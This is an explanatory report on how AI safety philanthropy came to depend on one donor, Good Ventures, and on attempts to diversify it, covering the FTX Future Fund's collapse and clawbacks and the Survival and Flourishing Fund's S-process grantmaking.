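# Donor diversification in AI safety philanthropy: strategies for creating independent funders and their track record

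## Why AI safety came to depend on one donor

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the misuse of current systems and the loss of human control over more capable ones. AI companies fund part of this work through their own research teams, and governments fund part through science agencies and state institutes. Non-profit research groups, think tanks, training programmes and university centres do much of the rest. They have little to sell and depend mainly on donations. Since the second half of the 2010s, the largest share of those donations has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist.

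The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures. Its partner, Open Philanthropy, researches causes, assesses applicants and recommends grants; Good Ventures makes the final decision and pays. (Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

Both organisations grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to ask how people can do the most good with their money and time. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today, and so give great weight to any risk of human extinction. The rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism and centres on the online forum LessWrong, was debating dangers from AI years before most universities took an interest. People in the field usually use "the community" to mean both groups together.

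Few donors funded AI safety in 2015. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and Open Philanthropy began making its own grants in the field. By about the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had recorded roughly $336 million in AI safety grants, on a narrow count that covers mainly research on risks from advanced AI. This was about 12 percent of its giving across all causes, but the grants were large enough for the recipients that a single one could provide most of a young organisation's budget. The median grant was about $257,000, and in 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley received $11 million over five years.

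Open Philanthropy's focus on Good Ventures helps to explain why no counterweight developed. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, explained in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that staff had concentrated on finding enough outstanding grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets and had planned to turn to other donors after that. A second large source, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in 2022 and collapsed within the year. Moskovitz later wrote that he had never thought two big funders were enough, "but I did think of it as momentum."

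### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The exits accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It did not close any whole programme, and it still planned to increase its total giving. The foundation said that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders, who wanted to narrow its work to strategies they believed in and had time to follow. It made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

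Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas, so outsiders pieced one together. Berger named one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore as a new field. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported losing support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals and, more speculatively, on digital sentience. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, had promised to support the insect work through 2026, but the other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure replacement funding.

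The longest list for AI safety came from Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, a post from the turn of 2024–25. Todd had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of a different donor, Jaan Tallinn. The categories are his own:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
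- questions that arise even if AI systems do what their makers intend, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth;
- the rationality community, including LessWrong, its parent organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups;
- outreach to high-school students.

Lightcone's separation from Open Philanthropy had begun earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong and some exploratory projects. Lightcone, which had lost its funding and was raising more, later told its supporters that even a small amount of "rationality community building" now ruled a project out. Rufus Pollock quotes the passage in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial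 crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*.

People disagree about how far Good Ventures has withdrawn from conservative groups. Some critics claimed that it would support nothing right of centre. Others in the forum thread pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for immigration policy, and to the criminal justice arm of the American Conservative Union. These grants were not for AI, and they predate the change. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes only that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

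Moskovitz gave further reasons in the discussion below the announcement. Every cause took some of his energy, he wrote, and more so where he lacked conviction. After long thought, he remained unpersuaded that money for insect welfare did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. Such areas were small, but their number kept growing. He also thought that work on digital minds encouraged the public to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious. He wanted "agency over our grants" as well, because he did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

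Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave a different account in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He argued that Moskovitz had become more anxious about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. Habryka said projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Moskovitz rejected the emphasis on reputation and said he felt responsible for where his money went. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. On either account, the donor decided based on his own concerns, so a grantee could do good work and still lose its main source of income.

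Good Ventures partly reversed course. On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that it would again consider funding work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The change came more than a year late for groups that had needed money in the meantime.

### The size of the dependence

Todd estimated around the start of 2025 that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He wrote that it often supplied 80 percent of the budget of organisations it was willing to support. Groups in the categories it excluded could reach perhaps 25 percent of the available capital. He judged that these groups had faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one for other applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round.

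These estimates come from an informed participant's post urging donors to give, and no calculation was published. They also leave Good Ventures' overall share fairly uncertain. If it supplied only a little over half of the money, groups outside its scope should have had access to nearly half. The 25 percent figure makes sense only if Good Ventures supplied closer to three quarters, or if other donors avoided the same groups.

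A small cut in a foundation's total giving can be a very large cut for a particular recipient. If an organisation gets 80 percent of its budget from one funder and that funder leaves, it must raise five times as much from its other sources to maintain its budget.

### The case for more funders

The most obvious reason to want other donors is protection against such an exit. Berger called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk, and thought that a broader base would spread the money and reduce the time and energy that Good Ventures spent on being so disproportionately large. But additional donors offer less protection if their wealth is in the same kind of asset, because they may have to cut back at the same time.

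More funders can also correct one funder's mistakes. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI had raised the value of technical safety research, and it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller, separate fund, was already funding such work.

A single donor cannot fund every kind of work. US law bars foundations from contributing to political campaigns. Todd estimated that perhaps more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence. He also thought a large grantmaker was likely to miss new organisations seeking less than $250,000, individual researchers, and applicants who needed an answer quickly. Small donors could find these projects early and refer the successful ones to Open Philanthropy.

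The source of a gift affects what a policy group can do with it, whereas a malaria charity can buy the same bed nets with anyone's money. A conservative think tank funded by donors its audience associates with the left has a harder time persuading that audience. Open Philanthropy therefore argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. For this purpose, a new donor must be visibly different from the old one, and the number of donors matters less.

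Open Philanthropy also argues that the field needs more money in total. It estimated climate philanthropy in 2023 at about $9–15 billion, some 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies that AI safety and security received roughly $450–750 million. Good Ventures could meet this need alone by giving more. Open Philanthropy also says it can typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in the field. It was recruiting donors when it made this claim, and it did not publish the calculation.

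### The case against

When ten funders each assess the same applicant, they repeat much of the same work, and the applicant fills in ten forms. Their assessments may also be worse. Open Philanthropy can afford full-time AI specialists, but a newcomer giving a few million dollars usually cannot. And when several funders review one proposal, each may assume that another has made the awkward phone calls to check on the applicant.

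Having more funders can also make harmful projects more likely to be funded, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Any one funder can back a project that the others have refused, so the funder that most overrates it tends to decide for everyone. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If *n* funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 percent for one funder, 27 percent for three and 65 percent for ten.

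The same arithmetic also supports diversification. If each funder wrongly rejects 30 percent of good projects, a good project that applies to three funders who judge independently will go unfunded less than 3 percent of the time (0.3³). Whether adding funders helps therefore depends on whether rejecting good projects or funding bad ones does more harm. A dull training course wastes its budget, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can turn legislators against every other group in the field. Funders can reduce the risk of backing a harmful project by telling one another why they rejected a proposal, but the more they rely on one another's opinions, the less each adds as an independent check.

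### Independent money and independent judgement

A funder can be independent of the dominant donor in where its money comes from and in how it chooses grants. An heiress who gave $5 million a year to whatever Open Philanthropy suggested could keep giving if Good Ventures left, but her grants would repeat any error in Open Philanthropy's reasoning. If Open Philanthropy instead gave $5 million a year to a committee of outside researchers to grant as they chose, the committee would bring fresh judgement but have nothing to grant once the payments stopped.

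The difference came up in the argument over the 2024 withdrawal. One participant, who had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a related programme meant to attract more donors, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged both and declined to fund them. Another replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay, since he was a truly independent donor, and that Open Philanthropy's money would not diversify funding in the long run. The first answered that he had wanted Open Philanthropy to cover only the costs of developing and running a service through which new donors could fund grants. Moskovitz expressed regret for the time lost.

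The common ways of organising gifts differ in who supplies the money and who decides where it goes. In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and one group chooses the grants. In regranting, a donor gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion, so many people can decide separately how one fortune is spent. A donor adviser recommends grants, but the wealthy donors being advised make the final decision, so how much independent judgement this arrangement adds depends on how often they refuse. Many wealthy Americans hold their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction. There is no legal deadline for granting the money to charities, so a donor can have committed money to charity that no organisation can yet spend.

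A funder can draw in new money by matching, which means offering a set amount for each dollar that others give. Open Philanthropy has occasionally offered to match gifts dollar for dollar. It also describes an implicit match, which arises because many of its leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. If such a group keeps Good Ventures' share just under half, each new dollar from elsewhere lets it accept almost one more from Good Ventures. This gives outside donors a reason to choose groups that Good Ventures already likes over groups it won't fund, which have no match to offer.

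## The FTX Future Fund: a second large donor that failed within a year

For a little over eight months in 2022, AI safety had a second very large donor with no financial tie to Good Ventures. The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all away. He worked as a trader and then founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. At the end of February 2022, the company's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. At launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI was one of its interests, alongside pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself.

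The foundation also named Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors. All three held senior posts at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Although the foundation had four major donors, their fortunes all depended on one business.

The Future Fund's money came from a new donor, but Nick Beckstead, who led its team, had already made grants at Open Philanthropy. He worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism.

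### Three ways to give money away

The team wanted to learn which methods of grantmaking could later handle much larger sums, so it ran several at once. In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Route | Awards | Total | AI awards | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
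| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| All routes | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

More than half of the money went to projects that staff had picked themselves. They gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups; and $2 million to Lightcone. The team had expected this way of choosing grants to have the least additional effect, because the best projects would find money elsewhere anyway, and it still thought so after the first months.

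The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 percent. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the movement or already working on its causes. One reader fairly objected that three weeks gave an outsider with a full-time job little chance to work out a proposal, so the result is weak evidence that such founders did not exist. The call also took about twice as much staff time as planned, much of it spent arguing over borderline cases, and the fund had no plans to repeat it soon.

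Staff were most enthusiastic about regranting, which the platform Manifund later took up. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly near the low end. Over 50 others had no budget but could recommend grants on a short form. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a trial lasting until the autumn. Regrantors sent projects to staff, who checked them for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The fund also paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of this payment depended on whether staff later chose to fund the same projects, so regrantors had some reason to guess what staff would like.

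By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Eleven awards of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the $31 million, including $5 million for Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant called Elicit. The 110 awards of less than $50,000 each totaled about $2 million.

Regranting mattered especially for AI, where it accounted for about four fifths of the awards and more than half of the money. Staff thought they would not have known about most of the regrantors' projects, but that they would probably have been happy to approve about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. By the fund's own assessment, then, the programme did more to find projects than to bring in different views about which ones deserved money.

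By August the fund's AI grants had reached about $32 million, though that figure may include money it never paid out. Open Philanthropy made about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023.

### The collapse

According to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024), FTX collapsed after news emerged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to cover Alameda's risky bets. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for stealing from customers, and he appealed.

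The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They also wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded their work.

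For some grantees, the grant was their salary. The fund had made more than 30 awards for training and career changes, from $1,450 to $175,000. The largest went to Braden Leach, a recent law graduate. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, which let him accept before a law firm's job offer expired. In June the fund cited this as an example of why speed matters. It also shows that a person might give up another job for a grant from a funder that would close before the end of the year. Nobody seems to have published how many career-changers lost part of their grants or went back to their old work.

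### How a clawback works

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can sue to recover payments the company made before it failed. The estate uses what it recovers, along with the company's remaining assets, to pay creditors, who at FTX were mainly customers.

US law gives an estate two main kinds of claim to recover payments. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from about 13 August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years, and longer under some state laws. The estate can win by showing either that the company moved money to cheat creditors, or that it was insolvent, or became insolvent through the payment, and did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return. Grants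 are exposed to the second argument because a donor usually gets little of market value back, so a recipient can lose even if it did nothing wrong.

Suppose a charity received $500,000 from FTX in May 2022, passed $100,000 to a researcher and spent the rest on salaries. The payment came too early for a preference claim but well within the two years. The estate may send a demand letter or sue without one. It can pursue the charity and also the researcher for her $100,000. The charity can pay, negotiate or fight the claim, for instance by arguing that FTX was still solvent in May. If the charity ignores the lawsuit, the court will probably rule against it by default. If the charity loses, it has to repay money it has already spent, probably by asking other donors.

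Small grantees had some reason not to worry. According to *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, an early legal note, fraudulent conveyance claims were harder to prove and tended to concern large or irregular transfers.

### What recipients paid back

The estate began by sending letters that asked politicians, political funds and others to return contributions. At the time, its lawyers were reviewing an estimated $93 million of political giving by FTX and its staff (Fortune, 2023).

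The largest known repayment by an effective altruist group came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other projects. *EV updates* announced that the charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million. The repayment was funded entirely by money from FTX and from donors who knew about and supported this use, so the charities could promise new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

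Other recipients took different paths:

- Stanford University decided to return all its FTX gifts, according to Pollard and Randles (2023), in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had received $6.5 million in 2022. Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, reported during Bankman-Fried's trial that the estate was looking into whether it could recover the money.
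- Lightcone had spent nearly all of its grant by the time FTX failed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a related research forum. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash. The estate refused, made no counter-offer and sued. The two sides later settled, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped to pay, according to a statement by Lightcone that CinnasVerses, a critic on an internet forum, quotes.

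A donor's failure can cost the remaining donors money. In Lightcone's case, money that Tallinn might have spent on new work paid for work that FTX had already funded.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring most claims. The newsletter writer Molly White found that it filed more than thirty lawsuits in the few days before the November 2024 deadline, several of them against political committees and non-profits. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said that anyone the estate had not sued should now be safe under US law, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate's lawyers would pursue a small grant in another country. After the deadline passed, another grantee gave the full value of a small grant to global poverty charities.

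The repayments mattered far more to the charities than to the creditors. The estate expected to have $14.7–16.5 billion to distribute, enough for at least 118 percent of what customer accounts had been worth in November 2022, according to The Paypers' *FTX obtains court approval for its bankruptcy plan*. Effective Ventures' payment was less than 0.2 percent of that sum. Still, the customers had never agreed to fund AI safety research, and when the estate began its claims, nobody could be sure they would get their money back. Making the period in which donations can be reclaimed from charities much shorter would protect innocent recipients, but it would also encourage owners of failing companies to give away assets before creditors could claim them.

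### Filling the gap

Much of the immediate help came from Open Philanthropy, the donor that FTX was supposed to balance. In November 2022 it invited applications from Future Fund grantees working in its focus areas who had not received their promised money, or who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it. It also arranged for its outside lawyers to write a general guide to clawbacks, so that small grantees would not each have to pay for the same advice.

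Tallinn's giving grew as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023. Several small grantmakers also opened in 2023. Four of them, including Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants, planned to give a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, some of it Tallinn's. The FTX Future Fund had set aside more than ten times as much for its regranting trial. Lightspeed received about 600 applications, a rough indication of demand but not of how many were worth funding.

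### What more donors would have changed

Many people took from FTX the lesson that two large donors are too few, which is right about the risk of a donor losing its fortune. Adding donors makes failures more common but each one smaller. Suppose that donors are of equal size, that each has a 10 percent chance of failing over some period, and that the failures are independent. With one donor, the field has a 10 percent chance of losing all its money. With two, the chance of losing everything falls to 1 percent, but the chance of losing at least one donor rises to 19 percent. With five, the chance of losing at least one is 41 percent. The expected loss is a tenth of the money in every case.

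Donors' failures are also rarely independent. Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost well over half its stock market value in 2022, the same year that Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished. A field with many donors can also contain organisations that have only one. Good Ventures survived, but a researcher whose whole income was an FTX grant could not get replacement funding from it at least until Open Philanthropy had reviewed her application.

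Adding donors does not make any of them more honest, and each new one has to be checked for fraud. In the comments below Beckstead and colleagues' letter, former Alameda employees described a mass departure in 2018 after disputes over Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, loose controls on money and the firm's ownership. They disagreed about the details, and one denied any elaborate conspiracy to hide them. Habryka wrote there that almost everyone he had spoken to had told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. These sources feared retaliation and asked for confidentiality, and none of them expected large-scale fraud.

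Lightcone took the money anyway. Habryka thought this would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere, and he expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. He refused to borrow from FTX to buy a property, because a loan would have tied the two organisations together for longer. Lightcone overlooked doubts about the donor partly because it wanted a second source of money. Having more funders to choose from might have made it easier to refuse, but only for people who had heard the warnings.

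Ordinary checks could at least have raised questions. In a comment on the launch announcement, an administrator at the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's status as a US charity. A tax document would not have exposed the theft at the exchange, but an independent audit of the business or former employees who could speak without fear might have.

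Having more donors can, however, limit how much each recipient loses to fraud. An organisation that took a tenth of its income from FTX had roughly that share to repay, before legal fees and any interest, while one that took nearly all its income from FTX could owe more than it had left. An honest donor who loses a fortune does less damage, because recipients can usually keep grants made while the donor was solvent.

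The scandal also damaged the reputations of people who had never taken FTX's money. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, and MacAskill, one of its best-known thinkers, had worked for his fund. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the criminal fraud. The charities published no further details but accepted that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* notes that Britain's Charity Commission ran its own inquiry. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal entity.

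It is hard to judge how much this harmed AI safety in particular, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and the surge of public interest in AI that followed may have hidden a loss of goodwill. More donors from within effective altruism would have given little protection, since the scandal affected them too. A think tank also backed by a conservative foundation or a European government could at least have pointed to supporters with no connection to Bankman-Fried.

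## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: one donor's money, many evaluators

Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, had been giving to AI safety for about a decade when FTX failed. He is an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype and later invested early in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Estimates from around 2024 put his wealth at about $900 million, compared with more than $12 billion for Moskovitz.

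Since 2019 Tallinn has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has tried to keep grant decisions from depending on any one person's opinions, including his own. The fund recruits a panel of outside evaluators for each round, and software combines their views into a list of recommended grants.

### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In an older description, the fund credits the method to Tallinn, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

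Applicants submit one form, at any time of year. About 40 people, whom the fund calls speculators, read the forms first and can approve small, fast grants. Approval guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round. According to the fund, more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. Evaluators can add other applicants but rarely do.

The fund and Tallinn then invite the evaluators, known as recommenders. Each has to skim every eligible application and studies some closely. For each applicant she wants to support, she draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good she expects the next dollar to do, given how much the applicant has already received. The curve usually slopes downwards. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a research group from closing, while the tenth $100,000 might pay for a larger office. The recommenders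 discuss and revise their curves over a series of meetings.

Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The software uses both sets of curves to calculate who would get what, so Tallinn can see how the grants would change if he trusted one recommender more and another less. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has served as a recommender four times, describes the algorithm as everyone taking turns giving to the best opportunity still open on their own list.

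Tallinn always has the final say and can adjust the results. In the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported a grant to MIT that he had made on his own, beyond what the process recommended. A round takes six to eight months.

### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $300,000 each, and a theory lab, a training course and a think tank apply. The table shows the value per dollar, on a scale from 0 to 10, that each recommender places on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

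| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory lab | 9, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 7, 6 | 7.5, 6, 5 |
| Think tank | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 8, 7 | 7.5, 6, 5 |

They take turns giving $100,000:

1. Ana gives to the lab, which she values at 9.
2. Ben gives to the think tank, at 10.
3. Ana gives to the lab again. Its second $100,000 is worth 7 to her, more than anything else on her list.
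4. Ben gives to the training course, at 9.
5. Ana now values more money for the lab at only 2. The course already has $100,000 from Ben, so she looks at its second step, which she values at 5, and gives to it.
6. Ben gives to the think tank again, at 8.

Each applicant ends up with $200,000, and the result is the same if Ben goes first. A committee that spent the same $600,000 according to the average scores would give $300,000 each to the course and the think tank. The lab would get nothing, because even its first $100,000 has an average score of 4.5, below the 5 for the third $100,000 to either of the others.

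Ben thinks the lab's work is worthless. Tallinn can stop Ana from funding it, but Ben can't. If Tallinn let Ana direct only $100,000, the lab would get only that much.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, generally ranking them above projects that everyone likes. That year it ran a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, which it had added in 2024 to look for work on freedom and fairness. The freedom panel accounted for 97 percent of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

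Under these rules, a project that many recommenders like fairly well can lose out, because each recommender funds her own favourites first. The fund partly corrects for this by adding an artificial recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. This recommender's allocations made up about a tenth of the money in 2025, but $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group for which the main panel had recommended no money.

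Letting one enthusiastic recommender decide also creates the unilateralist's curse within a single fund. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a colleague's grant but cannot veto it. In 2025, at least two disendorsed a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

Recommenders also have some reason to hide their enthusiasm. If Ana liked the think tank as much as Ben did, she could give it a low value, let him pay for it and save her own budget for the lab. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system a little, but he thinks their colleagues would notice and that honest participants do well enough.

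### Speculation grants

Six to eight months is a long wait for a group that needs to pay salaries, so speculation grants are meant to provide money sooner. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request. In early 2025 the speculators had about $20 million in total, up from an initial $4 million, and a typical budget was $400,000.

The grant counts as an advance on whatever the full round recommends. If the round recommends more than the organisation has already received, the fund later pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing more. In 2025 the recommenders settled on $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already received $433,911, so it kept that amount and got no further money.

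A speculator's budget grows or shrinks according to what the next panel thinks of her grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute:

- Her budget falls to $150,000.
- The next panel judges that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's very best dollar.
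- Tallinn decides how much to add to all the speculators' budgets together. Suppose this comes to three times the value that the panel found in their grants.
- Alice's budget rises by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

The money determines only how much Alice may recommend, and she never owns it. If she also sits on the panel, the software excludes her opinions when it values her grant.

This rewards speculators who are early to find projects that the next panel will consider good. Like the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, speculators who want to keep their influence have a reason to guess what their judges will like. They can still back something the panel will dislike, but their budgets will shrink if they do. The speculators may therefore add more speed than independent judgement.

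### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began to offer part of its money as matching pledges. Each pledge has a maximum, and the recipient chooses the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. Lightcone chose the lowest rate for a pledge of $500,000 and had to raise $2 million elsewhere to claim all of it. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the algorithm, which counted the outside money as part of the benefit.

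The fund listed 29 pledges worth $8.83 million. To collect it all, the recipients would have had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. One aim was to make them less dependent on Tallinn. But a match adds money to the field only if the outside donors would not have given anyway. A group that misses its target also loses income it might have received as an ordinary grant. All but $215,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.607 million depended on matching.

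### What the fund has given

The yearly totals below add up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

This comes to about $146 million across all causes. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that Lightspeed Grants organised, and the 2024 figure includes $4.1 million from a special round on security features that could be built into AI chips. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money depended on matching, so some of it may never reach the recipients.

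Most of the grants go to work on AI. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, sorted the 89 organisations in the 2025 round by cause area and assigned about $29 million, or 86 percent of the recommended money, to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity.

The 2025 grants went to several groups that Todd had listed as outside Good Ventures' scope. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation were together recommended about $3.7 million. Roughly half of that was in matching pledges, which these groups could collect only after finding other donors, having already lost access to the largest one. Much of the rest of the round went to organisations that Open Philanthropy had also funded, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the research group FAR AI.

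The fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, with half going to the main panel and $2–4 million to each of the freedom and fairness panels. The rest was for three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which includes research on raising human intelligence. Results were due in September for the first three panels and in November for the new rounds.

### How well it chooses

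Tallinn seems satisfied with the recommendations. In most rounds he has given more than the fund estimated, and in 2025 he gave $35 million when the estimate was $10–20 million. But his satisfaction is weak evidence that the grants did any good. The fund's announcements list who should get how much and for what purpose, but don't report what earlier grantees achieved. Speculation grants are valued later, but only according to another panel's opinion, and usually within months.

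One early choice looks perceptive. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes $352,000 of this to the freedom panel and only $71,000 to the main one. The following spring the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that reached readers far outside the field. The main panel then recommended $1.53 million for the group in 2025. A few enthusiastic evaluators had found the group before most of their colleagues were willing to fund it, although the scenario's large readership doesn't prove that it was accurate or useful.

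#### Too many applications, too little time

The fund expects recommenders to work about 30 hours on a round. Mowshowitz reported that the 2026 panel had more than 200 applications, even after the speculators had filtered them. A recommender who read them all in 30 hours would have at most nine minutes for each, with no time left for meetings. If the twelve recommenders of 2025 had worked only 30 hours apiece, each would have directed about $95,000 per hour.

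Mowshowitz always worked longer than this, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He partly blamed rules that made recommenders return to every application several times. He also thought the 2026 round had better tools, more money and much stronger applicants than earlier ones, and he still favoured the method.

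In a comment on Habryka's announcement of his own platform, *Lightcone Commons*, a defender of the fund pointed out that recommenders only have to skim all the applications and can choose which to evaluate. Skimming makes the workload manageable, but it favours applicants the recommender already knows, such as established groups they may have followed for years, over newcomers who have only a few minutes to make an impression.

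#### Evaluators who are also grantees

The people best placed to judge AI safety projects often run such projects themselves. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, president and chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sat on the main panel in 2025, when the institute received one of the largest recommendations. Habryka helped design the S-process and is a speculator, and his organisation received a recommendation of $1.3 million.

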